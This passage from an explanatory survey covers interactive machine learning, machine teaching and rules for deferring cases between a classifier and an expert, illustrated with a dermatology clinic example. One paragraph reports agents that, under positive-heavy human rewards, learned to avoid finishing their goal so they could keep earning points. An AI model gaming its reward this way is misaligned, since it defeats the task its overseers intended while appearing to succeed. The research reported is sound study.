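In the silent mode, only six of the 24 people taught Simon exactly the right concept. All three questioning modes gave significantly better results, with no significant difference between them. People preferred these modes to the silent one and thought Simon was more intelligent when he asked questions. This complicates the usual lesson that people hate being queried. Some complained about the constant stream of questions, but others found it easy. One of them said "I didn't have to think", which is a concern if the design relies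 on the teacher to notice mistakes.

When people had to choose between the conditional and invitation modes, two-thirds chose the invitation mode, which gave them more control. People could ignore Simon's questions, and they answered the largest share in the constant mode, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when he asked less often. This was possibly because more of the questions in the other two modes were useless. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so he sometimes needed an uninformative question to get to a useful one, and teachers often noticed. People who had started out in charge may also have been reluctant to give up control.

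The study's design could account for part of the difference from the silent mode. Everybody taught in that mode first, so they had more practice by the time Simon started asking questions. Each mode also always used the same concept, and participants found some concepts more intuitive than others.

A second study, *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), looked at which questions a robot should ask. The researchers first watched 12 people use videos to learn simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to imitate a sandwich. On average, each person asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% concerned a feature of the task, such as whether it mattered how they gripped an object. Another 14% asked whether an action was correct, which is closest to a request for a label, and 4% asked for a demonstration.

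Eighteen other people then taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and answered questions that the experimenters had scripted. Thirteen thought the questions about features were the smartest, and ten found the requests for labels easiest to answer. Answers took about 3 seconds for labels, 7 for features and 24 for demonstrations. Nearly everyone answered label and feature questions with a plain yes or no, even when the truth was more complicated. One person approved a way of pouring cereal, and mentioned only in the questionnaire that it "would only work for a full box of cereal". A robot that learned from this "yes" could fail when the box was partly empty.

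### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

In an example from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), an engineer called Alice moves her colleague Bob's email about hockey into her "sports" folder. Her action doesn't show the email program whether the reason was the topic or the sender. In explanatory debugging, the program displays the reasons for its prediction and the user edits them.

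The EluciDebug prototype sorts messages into topics such as hockey and baseball. For every word, it calculates the ratio of how common the word is in each topic's training messages. It multiplies these ratios together and by the ratio of the folder sizes. The screen shows the words in a cloud, with a colour for each topic and larger type for words that favour one topic more strongly.

For example, suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size. A message contains "stanley", which is four times as common in hockey messages, and "pitch", which is twice as common in baseball messages. The odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of hockey (a probability of about 67%). If the user makes "pitch" count eight to one for baseball, the odds become 4 × ⅛ = ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of baseball. The change also applies to every other message that contains "pitch", so one edit can replace many labels.

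Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a traditional system that did not show its reasoning. EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But sorting emails by topic suits the method unusually well, because most people know what the words mean and the arithmetic is simple enough to display. Even with text, users of an earlier tool struggled to choose among thousands of words and couldn't always see why changing one word affected messages that seemed unrelated.

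Photographs have no list of words to edit. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, present a method called CAIPI that works with many kinds of classifier. Suppose the clinic's scoring software learned from a hospital where doctors placed a ruler beside worrying lesions, and it now gives a high score to any photograph with a ruler in it. One round of CAIPI would go like this:

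1. The software selects a photograph and predicts "refer".
2. An explanation program tries out versions of the photograph with different parts missing, and records how the prediction changes. It uses the results to estimate which few parts mattered most, and highlights the ruler.
3. The dermatologist agrees that the lesion needs referral, but marks the ruler as irrelevant.
4. The software makes, say, five copies of the photograph with something else in place of the ruler. It labels them all "refer" and adds them to the training set.
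5. The software retrains the classifier and selects another photograph.

Teso and Kersting call this case "right for the wrong reasons". In ordinary active learning, the dermatologist would have answered only "refer", which would have matched the prediction and could have strengthened the link between rulers and referral. CAIPI requires no feedback if the prediction and the reason are both right, and only the correct label if the prediction is wrong.

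In Teso and Kersting's experiments with text and images, correcting explanations improved both the models' predictions and their explanations. But the explanation only approximates how the model treats one photograph, so the dermatologist may correct a fault that isn't there. Early in training, explanations can be arbitrarily bad, and Teso and Kersting suggest leaving them out for the first few rounds. The five copies show the software that a lesion without a ruler can need referral, but fixing the ruler problem also requires examples of harmless lesions next to rulers.

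Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues warn in *No Explainability without Accountability* that explanations can also encourage over-reliance or undermine trust. If the software highlights the darkest part of a lesion, for example, the dermatologist may accept its answer without looking at the rest of the photograph.

### A correct label that moves the cut-off the wrong way

Suppose the clinic starts again with four labelled lesions. The dermatologist has answered "do not refer" at 0.12 and 0.31, and "refer" at 0.49 and 0.70. The software puts the cut-off midway between 0.31 and 0.49, at 0.40. The correct cut-off is still 0.37, so the classifier would miss about 300 referrals a year.

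While browsing, the dermatologist notices that the classifier would refer a lesion with a score of 0.45. The lesion is a harmless mole that the patient has scratched, and the scab has raised its score. She correctly changes the answer to "do not refer". The cut-off now has to lie between 0.45 and 0.49, so the software moves it to 0.47. Scratched moles are rare, but many ordinary lesions score between 0.37 and 0.47, and the classifier will now miss about 1,000 referrals a year.

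This looks like progress on her screen, because the classifier now agrees with all five of her labels, up from four before the correction. If the software had moved the cut-off to 0.37, where it belongs, the scratched mole would still be misclassified and she might think that her correction had failed.

A more cautious program could treat the mole as an exception, especially if it had many other labels near 0.45. But Kulesza and colleagues recommend that a system always honour the user's feedback, because people stop giving it if the system seems to ignore them. They also recommend letting users undo their changes, but this helps only if the dermatologist realises something has gone wrong. She could find out by testing the classifier on 200 randomly chosen photographs, where she should expect about six mistakes before the correction and about 20 after it.

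She wanted to correct the scab's effect on the score. CAIPI would not help here, because when a prediction is wrong it asks only for a label. Controls like EluciDebug's would be more useful if the software could show the scab as a separate reason and let her reduce its weight.

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found a similar gap between visible and real progress. They asked 25 people with some knowledge of machine learning to improve a classifier that had learned from 400 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Participants saw 56 words one at a time and decided whether the classifier should keep using each one. The screen showed how each choice would affect the classifier's F1 score on another 100 reviews.

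By the end, the average score on those 100 reviews had risen from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that played no part in the process, it had fallen from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people made the classifier worse, but the improvement they saw on the screen was misleading. With only 100 reviews, changing a handful of predictions can produce a gain of that size.

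Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different data, classifiers and ways of choosing words. On average, the edits helped slightly with 500 examples and hurt slightly with 5,000. This makes sense, because people have less to add when the data already contain most of what they know. The study covers only choices about words and phrases, and they say the results may not apply to other kinds of interaction. They recommend asking people to assess the quality of the training data and analyse the model's errors instead of fine-tuning its details.

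### When to stop, and what praise means

In active learning, training often stops when the budget runs out, but in interactive learning it may stop based on the user's impression of the model. In the experiment with Simon, people overestimated what Simon had learned in the silent mode, which encourages a teacher to stop too early. In the questioning modes they underestimated it and kept teaching after Simon had nothing left to learn, so those sessions were not significantly shorter.

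The dermatologist might stop after checking ten random photographs and finding no mistakes. If the classifier misses the pale melanomas, which make up 5% of lesions, it would still pass this test about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. She would need to check 59 photographs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pale melanoma. If she picks the photographs herself, these figures don't apply, and she may keep picking the kinds of lesion she has just corrected.

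People's feedback also depends on what the model is doing at the time. Amershi and colleagues describe studies in which people trained simulated agents by giving them rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people gave far more positive rewards than negative ones, and Knox and Stone showed how this can teach an agent to avoid its goal. Suppose a user gives an agent one point for each sensible step and five points for reaching its goal, which ends the task. An agent that takes ten extra sensible steps before finishing earns ten extra points, and one that never finishes can earn even more. Knox and Stone found that many agents trained this way did learn to avoid the goal, and later developed an algorithm that prevented it.

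A person can reward an agent to judge what it has done or to guide what it does next. In an experiment with a simulated cook, people rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl, although the instructions said that rewards were for past actions. The cook learned significantly better after the researchers changed the system to accept this guidance. A record of rewards can therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was doing when it received them.

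### Does correcting a language model count?

A conversation with a language model does not normally count as interactive machine learning. The definition requires training, and a typed correction normally leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, unchanged. The two look very similar because the user can object to part of an answer and get a new one within seconds.

Saghafian and Idan doubt that prompting produces real learning. They cite studies from 2021 and 2022 suggesting that a prompt mainly puts the user's request into a form the model can handle better. They add that this is one view in an unsettled debate. Those studies tested models that are now very old, so they are weak evidence about how current models respond to corrections.

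A system can also store corrections in a memory instead of changing its weights. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022) presents TeachMe, a question-answering system that does this with users' corrections. In one example, TeachMe wrongly answers a user's question about whether a magnet can attract a penny. The user adds the fact that a penny is made of copper, but the answer is still wrong because TeachMe also relies on the false premise that magnets attract copper. Simply marking the answer wrong would not have revealed both errors. Once the user corrects the second one, TeachMe gives the right answer and keeps both facts in its memory for later questions.

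It therefore seems reasonable to count TeachMe as interactive learning, if "the model" includes its memory, and to treat an ordinary chat as temporary steering. The practical difference is whether a correction still affects the next case in a new conversation. Suppose the dermatologist uses a language model to label photographs and tells it to ignore scabs. The instruction affects only that batch if it disappears when she closes the window, but if the clinic adds it to every future request, it can affect all 10,000 patients a year, even though the model's weights don't change. The instruction could also do as much harm as the label on the scratched mole, because some skin cancers bleed and form scabs.

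## Machine teaching, where the person chooses the training examples

In machine teaching, a dermatologist starts from a rule she already knows and chooses as few examples as possible to convey it to a classifier, rather than correcting the classifier's mistakes as she works. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, calls this the inverse of machine learning because it starts with the model and works back to a training set.

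Teachers use examples to train a model on something they already know because most knowledge doesn't come as a number. If the clinic's dermatologist knew that the correct cut-off was 0.37, she could type it in. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones but can't put that boundary directly into a student's head, so she shows the student well-chosen rocks. Similarly, people may know exactly what they want a program to extract from web pages but be unable to write down its parameters.

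### The smallest training set that works

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how to count the examples a teacher needs. Let C be the set of rules that the learner considers possible, such as all the cut-offs between 0 and 1, and let c be the rule that the teacher wants to convey. A teaching sequence for c is a list of correctly labelled examples that rules out everything in C except c. The *teaching dimension* of C is then:

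TD(C) = the maximum, over all c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c

The teaching dimension is therefore the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in the set, if the teacher chooses them as well as possible. For the clinic's pool of photographs it is 2, because the highest-scoring "do not refer" photograph and the lowest-scoring "refer" photograph together determine the label of every other photograph in the pool.

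Some rules that sound simple take many examples to teach. To adapt an example from Goldman and Kearns, suppose there are 200 photographs of lesions, and either all the lesions need referral or all but one do. That gives the learner 201 possible rules. If there is an exception, the teacher only has to show that one photograph. If there isn't, she has to show all 200, because any photograph she left out could be the exception. The teaching dimension is therefore 200, the largest possible with 200 photographs. If "refer every lesion" were not among the possible rules, it would be 1.

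Finding the shortest sequence can also be hard. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that eliminate all of them. This is the set-cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that for one natural family of logical formulas the teaching dimension grows exponentially, so even a perfect teacher would need impractically many examples.

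Goldman and Kearns ask for a perfect result. Zhu and colleagues instead let the teacher trade accuracy against effort:

minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η·|D|, where θ̂ = A(D)

Here D is the training set and |D| is its size. A is the learning algorithm, θ̂ is the model it learns from D, θ* is the model the teacher wants, and η is the penalty for each example. The teacher has to work out which model the learner would produce from each training set she considers. If the penalty is high, she may settle for a small set that gets the learner close to the target.

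### Two lesions against ten questions

Suppose the dermatologist does know that the cut-off is 0.37. She shows the software a lesion at 0.3695, labelled "do not refer", and one at 0.3705, labelled "refer". Any cut-off that fits both labels is within 0.0005 of the correct one, so the classifier will misroute at most about five of the 10,000 patients a year. Zhu and colleagues introduce the field by comparing this result with random labelling and active learning, and the gap widens as the clinic asks for more precision:

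| Largest acceptable error in the cut-off | Patients misrouted a year, at most | Random labels, roughly | Active-learning questions | Taught examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 14 | 2 |

The last column slightly undervalues active learning, because its questions also find the cut-off. A dermatologist who can recognise a lesion that needs referral, but has never thought about scores, would first have to find where in the ranking her answers change. The quickest way is to keep halving the interval, which takes about 14 looks in a pool of 10,000 photographs. She would then have done all the work of active learning before teaching anything. Teaching saves effort if she already knows the cut-off, or if she can reuse the same two lesions to train the software at fifty other clinics.

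### What the teacher has to get right

The two-lesion result depends on the teacher knowing the cut-off, knowing how the learner generalises, and having suitable lesions to show.

If she wrongly believes that the cut-off is 0.40, she will choose lesions at 0.3995 and 0.4005, and the classifier will learn 0.40 and miss about 300 referrals a year. Accidentally mislabelling a lesion could be worse. If she labels both of her original lesions "refer", the software learns only that the cut-off is below 0.3695. If it then picks the middle of the remaining interval, about 0.185, the clinic will send some 1,850 patients a year to hospital unnecessarily.

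A large random sample offers some protection against labeling mistakes. Among 1,000 random labels, a mistaken "do not refer" at 0.60 would contradict about 230 "refer" labels with lower scores, and somebody would probably notice. A minimal teaching set has no spare examples to contradict a bad one. Someone who wants the model to fail, and can insert examples into its training data, can be just as efficient. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that systems which take human advice have to estimate how credible each adviser is, but two labels from one person provide very little evidence for that estimate.

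The fewer examples a teacher wants to use, the more she must know about the learner. Goldman and Kearns require a teaching sequence to work for every learner that fits its examples, partly to stop teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code. A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm can sometimes use fewer examples without such a code. If the clinic's software always picks the middle of the remaining interval, she can show it a single lesion at 0.74, correctly labelled "refer". The cut-off must then lie between 0 and 0.74, so the software picks exactly 0.37.

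But suppose the software actually puts the cut-off at the lowest "refer" it has seen. It would learn a cut-off of 0.74 from the same lesion, and 3,700 patients a year who should have gone to hospital would go home. With the original pair, it would set the cut-off at 0.3705, which is wrong for only about five patients.

Zhu and colleagues give a similar example with a learner that fits a line, y = θx, but pulls its estimate of the slope towards zero. From one data point, it learns θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. A teacher who wants a slope of 1, and believes that λ is 1, can compensate by exaggerating y and supplying the point x = 1, y = 2, which gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner gets a slope of 2/3. A learner that knows what the teacher assumed could correct the error by treating the point as x = 1, y = 3. A teacher who is unsure of λ could also test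 the learner after a few examples and adjust.

A pool of 10,000 photographs will almost certainly contain two lesions with scores on either side of the cut-off and less than 0.001 apart. With only 200 photographs, the chance of finding such a pair is under 2%. The dermatologist could edit a photograph until its score was right, but artificial examples have other problems. Those generated in early active-learning research included unreadable characters, and a classifier that uses the whole image, not just the score, might learn to recognise the editing.

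### What people do when they teach

For *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They were then told to hold up photographs for the robot one at a time, using as few as they felt necessary. Participants didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

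None of them started with the two objects on either side of their own boundary, although by the theory they should have. Twenty started with the object they considered most graspable and six with the least graspable. Participants used about eight examples on average and at most 15. Fourteen began with an example of each kind, usually from the extremes, and tended to work inwards. Another fourteen mostly moved along the ruler in one direction. The remaining three showed only graspable objects, from which a learner cannot work out where graspability ends. All three were in the group that could talk freely to the robot, and may have thought they had explained the rule in words.

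Most participants said afterwards that they wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues argue that this makes sense if the learner might be paying attention to the wrong thing. In their model, every object has several features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer depends only on whether the first feature is above ½. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature cut-offs that fit its examples so far. After one positive example, with a first feature of a, and one negative example, with a first feature of b, its expected error rate is:

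R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

Here c is the total difference between the two examples on the irrelevant features. With nine irrelevant features, c is about 3. If the teacher picks two examples right at the boundary, a and b are both about ½ and R is 3/6, or 50%, the same as guessing. The examples barely differ on the feature that matters, so nearly every rule that still fits them uses an irrelevant feature. The best choice is a = 0.94 and b = 0.06, which reduces the error rate to about 44%. That is still poor, but further examples quickly rule out the irrelevant features, and the best examples then move towards the boundary.

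According to the model, it is best to start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features. The two borderline lesions are therefore good first examples for a classifier that receives only a score, but bad ones for a classifier that receives the whole photograph. Khan and colleagues devised this explanation after seeing how people taught, and they left it to later work to test whether people start at the boundary when objects differ in only one way.

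Curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues presented in 2009, also starts with clear cases and moves to difficult ones. The examples can be a fixed set, with the teacher deciding only their order. Order can matter for the many algorithms that adjust the model a little after each example, but not for software that considers all its examples at once. Zhu and colleagues report that for perceptron-type algorithms, which draw a straight boundary and correct it step by step, the guarantees on learning speed are much better when examples far from the boundary come first. Human learners can benefit too. Khan and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese speakers became better at telling an English "r" from an "l" if they heard exaggerated versions first.

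People can also learn to teach better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, had 160 people teach a simulated robot to recognise types of cartoon face. An "angry face", for instance, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth. In the version with 16 features, the other 14 didn't matter, and four examples were enough:

1. Show an angry face.
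2. Change all 14 irrelevant features and show the result, which is still an angry face. This rules out all of them at once.
3. Change only the eyebrows, and show that the face is no longer angry.
4. Put the eyebrows back, change only the mouth, and show that this face isn't angry either.

Of the 80 people who taught without instructions, 17 gave the robot enough information to identify the right rule, and one of them used the fewest possible examples. Of the 80 who received instructions like these, 41 gave enough information, and 17 of them used the fewest possible examples. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly with instructed teachers and 39% with the others. The robot answered "not sure" unless all the remaining rules gave the same answer, so 39% does not mean it did worse than guessing. Of the 80 instructed teachers, 57 reported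 no problems with the instructions, so many must have departed from the ideal sequence without noticing.

The learner could provide such instructions. Zhu and colleagues point out that software can describe a good lesson before it has learned the target. For example, the clinic's program could display an instruction that, if the cut-off were 0.30, the dermatologist should show it a "do not refer" example at 0.29 and a "refer" example at 0.31.

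### Machine teaching as better tools

"Machine teaching" also has a quite different meaning. A 2017 Microsoft paper by Simard, Amershi and colleagues, also titled *Machine Teaching*, uses the term for research that makes "the teacher more productive at building machine learning models". The teacher is anyone who knows the subject, and the aim is to give that person good tools, whether or not the training set is small.

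They describe how a company might typically build a model. Someone writes labelling guidelines and sends out, say, 50,000 examples for labelling, then discovers that the guidelines were wrong and starts again. Machine learning experts and engineers join later, and each round takes weeks. By the time the model breaks, the people who understood it may have left.

In the kind of machine teaching Simard and colleagues describe, the teacher may not know the target at the start. Someone training a classifier to find web pages about gardening might count botanical gardens at first and later decide against it. Simard and colleagues call this *concept evolution* and want tools that make it easy. If the teacher has put botanical gardens in their own category, she can change her mind with one edit instead of relabelling every page. A dermatologist who kept scratched moles in a separate category could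 do the same.

They also want teachers to be able to add features, meaning new measurements for the model to use. Labels alone may not be enough for the clinic's pale melanomas. If the dermatologist labels a pale melanoma at 0.07 as "refer" and a harmless mole at 0.30 as "do not refer", no cut-off fits both, however many examples she adds. If she added a second measurement, of pigment, the software could learn to treat pale lesions differently.

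The two kinds of machine teaching differ in how much the teacher must know about the learning algorithm. In the mathematical kind, she usually needs to know it in detail to find the smallest training set. Simard and colleagues want to hide the algorithm from her, as a programming language hides the workings of the processor, and they accept that an expert who tuned everything by hand would get a more accurate model. Their approach seems much more realistic for a clinic, where nobody is likely to know how a neural network will generalise from two photographs, but it doesn't guarantee how many examples she will need.

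### Teaching people when to rely on a model

The same mathematics can help choose examples for human students, including people learning what a model is good at. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a short training course for this purpose. Their method assumes that people apply what they learn from an example to similar cases, and otherwise follow their previous habits. It repeatedly adds whichever example would prevent the most errors by the person and the AI together. If people generalise cautiously enough, the chosen examples provide at least 63% of the greatest improvement possible with the same number of examples.

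To test the method, they asked 150 online workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. The workers could answer each question themselves or press a button to let an AI answer it. They simulated the AI so that its strengths would be known exactly. It was always right on some of 11 topics, such as football or politics, and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 workers first worked through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two related examples, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. All groups then answered 15 test questions without feedback.

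On a 100-point scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, the taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The untaught workers had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught workers scored higher than the untaught workers on questions they chose to answer themselves, 67.6 to 57.6. But they scored lower on questions they left to the AI, 50.7 to 57.8, because the taught workers more often relied on it when it was wrong.

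Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right lessons. Some of the others generalised too far, writing for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. Workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. Understanding the AI probably helped, but workers who wrote accurate lessons may also have been more careful readers. In a separate simulation with images, where the simulated student generalised exactly as the method assumed, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. Real students are much less predictable, and a person teaching an unfamiliar algorithm has the same difficulty.

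Half the workers couldn't put the lesson into words, so the next version gave them a written one. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, collected people's decisions with and without an AI, and looked for groups of similar cases in which people trusted it too much or too little. A language model then described each group in a sentence, and the program refined each description using cases that the description wrongly included or left out. When people had to spot traffic lights in noisy images, learning these rules beforehand raised the joint accuracy of person and AI by 5.2%. On multiple-choice exam questions it made no difference, and showing people recommendations without training made their results worse. This may be because people can see that an image is dark or blurred, but it is harder to tell which exam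 questions an AI will get wrong.

At the clinic, the dermatologist could learn from a few well-chosen photographs that the classifier misses pale melanomas. If she learned exactly that, she could catch as many as 500 missed referrals a year. If she instead concluded that the classifier was unreliable on all light-coloured lesions, and those made up a fifth of the total, she would have to judge 2,000 lesions a year herself, most of them unnecessarily. She also has to be able to trust what she is taught. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a course with faked AI answers could persuade workers to rely on an unreliable system.

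Even an accurate lesson can go out of date. If the clinic retrains the classifier and it starts to recognise pale melanomas, the dermatologist may keep overruling it out of habit, and some of her corrections will be mistakes. There is little evidence about how long such habits last. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, found that few studies track how people's reliance changes over time, and that most focus more on people who trust a system too much than on those who trust it too little.

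## Rules for dividing cases between a model and an expert

A dermatologist who has learned where the classifier goes wrong still has to look at every lesion before deciding whether to rely on the classifier. A clinic that sees 10,000 lesions a year may prefer a rule that sends her some of them and leaves the rest to the classifier. The rule could depend on the patient's risk, on the classifier's confidence, or on whether she or the classifier is more likely to be right.

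To compare such rules, suppose the clinic has 1,000 lesions for which later tests showed the correct answer:

| Group | Lesions | Model's error rate | Dermatologist's error rate | Model's errors | Dermatologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 2% | 5% | 14 | 35 |
| Unusual | 200 | 30% | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 45% | 45% | 45 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 11.9% | 10% | 119 | 100 |

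The model's training data included few lesions like the unusual ones, but the dermatologist has often seen such lesions. The ambiguous ones look much the same whether or not they are dangerous, so both she and the model do little better than chance. If each group goes to whoever makes fewer errors on it, 14 + 20 + 45 = 79 errors remain, the fewest that any division of these groups can achieve. The dermatologist has time for 200 lesions.

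### Fixed criteria

The simplest rule does not use the model's output. For example, the clinic could send the dermatologist every lesion from a patient who has had skin cancer before. Staff can state this rule in a sentence and check that the software follows it, and the rule still works when the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

This rule doesn't use her time very well, however. Suppose 200 of the lesions come from such patients, in a typical mix of 140 routine, 40 unusual and 20 ambiguous ones. Total errors fall from 119 to about 115, no better than if the clinic had picked 200 lesions at random. Most of the lesions she sees are routine, and she makes more mistakes on those than the model does. The rule may still be worthwhile if mistakes harm these patients much more than others, because it reduces the errors among them from about 24 to 20.

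### Chow's reject option

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer when it is not confident enough. (The program rejects the case, not the patient.) *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) traces the idea back at least to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, whose rule is still the usual starting point. It assumes that a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount c. If the model's most probable label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the model should reject the case when:

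1 − p > c

With c = 0.35, the clinic's model would reject only the ambiguous lesions. With c = 0.20, it would also reject the unusual ones, for a total of 300. Choosing c is difficult, and Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) note in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* that the right value depends heavily on the context. If c were set to the dermatologist's average error rate of 10%, the model would again reject 300 lesions, and she would spend a third of her time on ambiguous ones, where she is no better than the model.

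Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would still hardly help with the pale melanomas that the classifier confidently scores between 0.05 and 0.10. To catch them, the clinic would have to reject nearly every "do not refer" answer.

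Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish this kind of rejection, for cases close to the decision boundary, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike the training data. In one medical example, a system makes no prediction for patients younger than those it learned from. At the clinic, a good novelty detector would pick out the 200 unusual lesions and reach 79 errors without any information about the dermatologist. That result is partly luck, because sending her those lesions might not help at all if they were as new to her as to the model.

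### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, designers usually set a target for coverage, the share of cases the model decides, instead of a penalty for each rejection. For a target of 80%, the software takes a set of lesions the model wasn't trained on, finds the confidence level that 20% of them fall below, and rejects any new lesion below that level. The set excludes training examples because the model's confidence on them can be misleading.

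The usual measure of success is the *selective risk*, which for simple right-or-wrong scoring is the model's error rate on the cases it keeps:

selective risk = errors on the cases the model decides / number of cases it decides

Designers can fix the coverage and minimise this risk, or fix the highest risk they will accept and maximise the coverage.

At 80% coverage, the clinic's model hands its 200 least confident cases to the dermatologist. These are all the ambiguous lesions and half the unusual ones. The model makes 14 + 30 = 44 errors on the other 800, so its selective risk is 5.5%, less than half its original error rate. But the dermatologist makes 45 + 10 = 55 errors on her 200, so together they make 99.

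If the clinic sends her all 200 unusual lesions instead, the model decides the ambiguous ones. It makes 59 errors on its 800 lesions, a selective risk of 7.4%, but she makes only 20, and the total falls to 79. A manager who looked only at the model's selective risk would choose the other rule, which leads to 20 more errors.

### Learning to defer

To find the better division, the clinic has to estimate the dermatologist's error rate as well as the model's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). One of their examples is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better to let the model answer.

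Let f(x) be the model's answer for case x, m the expert's answer and y the correct one. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model decides it. Over n cases, the error rate of the whole system, or *system loss*, is:

L(f, r) = (1/n) · Σ [(1 − r(xᵢ)) · 1{f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} + r(xᵢ) · 1{mᵢ ≠ yᵢ}]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. For each case, only one of the two terms counts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best possible system uses the most accurate classifier and defers whenever:

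P(m = y | x) ≥ P(ŷ | x)

Here ŷ is again the most probable label, so the case goes to the expert if she is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a penalty of c for each deferral, in which the system should defer only when doing so reduces the expected error by at least c.

For the clinic, that reduction is 20 percentage points on unusual lesions, zero on ambiguous ones and minus 3 on routine ones. With c = 0, the rule also defers the ambiguous lesions, because it resolves ties in the expert's favour. Even a cost of 0.01 is enough to keep them with the model. The next table gives the total errors when the clinic defers its least confident cases first, and when it defers those with the largest expected reduction first:

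| Lesions deferred | Errors, least confident first | Errors, largest reduction first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 119 |
| 100 | 119 | 99 |
| 200 | 99 | 79 |
| 300 | 79 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If the model's confidence alone decides which cases to defer, the first 100 deferrals achieve nothing, because its confidence is lowest on the lesions that the dermatologist can't judge either. The two orders would be the same if she had the same error rate on every lesion. Madras and colleagues proved the general result that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every case.

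They tested the idea on criminal and health records, with simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. One decision-maker was unreliable about a subgroup, such as younger defendants, and less accurate overall than the model. The best deferral systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker, because they deferred more often on the people the decision-maker judged well. However, the extra information about defendants was whether they had gone on to commit a violent crime. This revealed the answer for those who had, and real experts rarely know that much.

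Deferral also affects how errors fall on different groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system for detecting offensive tweets and measured how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the system deferred by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. With a different simulated expert, the combined system's gap was 0.151. The clinic would therefore have to check the combined system for unequal treatment of patients, since separate checks on the model and the dermatologist could understate or overstate the problem.

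### What the expert's record must contain

To estimate the dermatologist's chance of being right, the clinic needs cases with both her answer and the correct one, and the two must come from different sources. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-rays where the correct label comes from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer comes from a radiologist outside that group. If the clinic used the dermatologist's own labels as the truth, she would appear to make no mistakes, and the best rule would send her every lesion.

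The rule only has to predict how often she is right about lesions that look like this one. The clinic doesn't need to know how she reaches her answers, even though she may feel the lesion or ask about the patient's family while the model has only a photograph. The rule could also help with the pale melanomas, if the lack of pigment is visible in the photograph and the record has enough of them to show that the model usually misses them and she doesn't.

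### Training the model and the rule together

The obvious way to divide cases between a classifier and an expert is to train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and then give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. This works if the classifier is flexible enough and has plenty of data, because the best classifier is then the same with or without an expert. A limited classifier may do better if its training focuses on the cases the expert won't handle.

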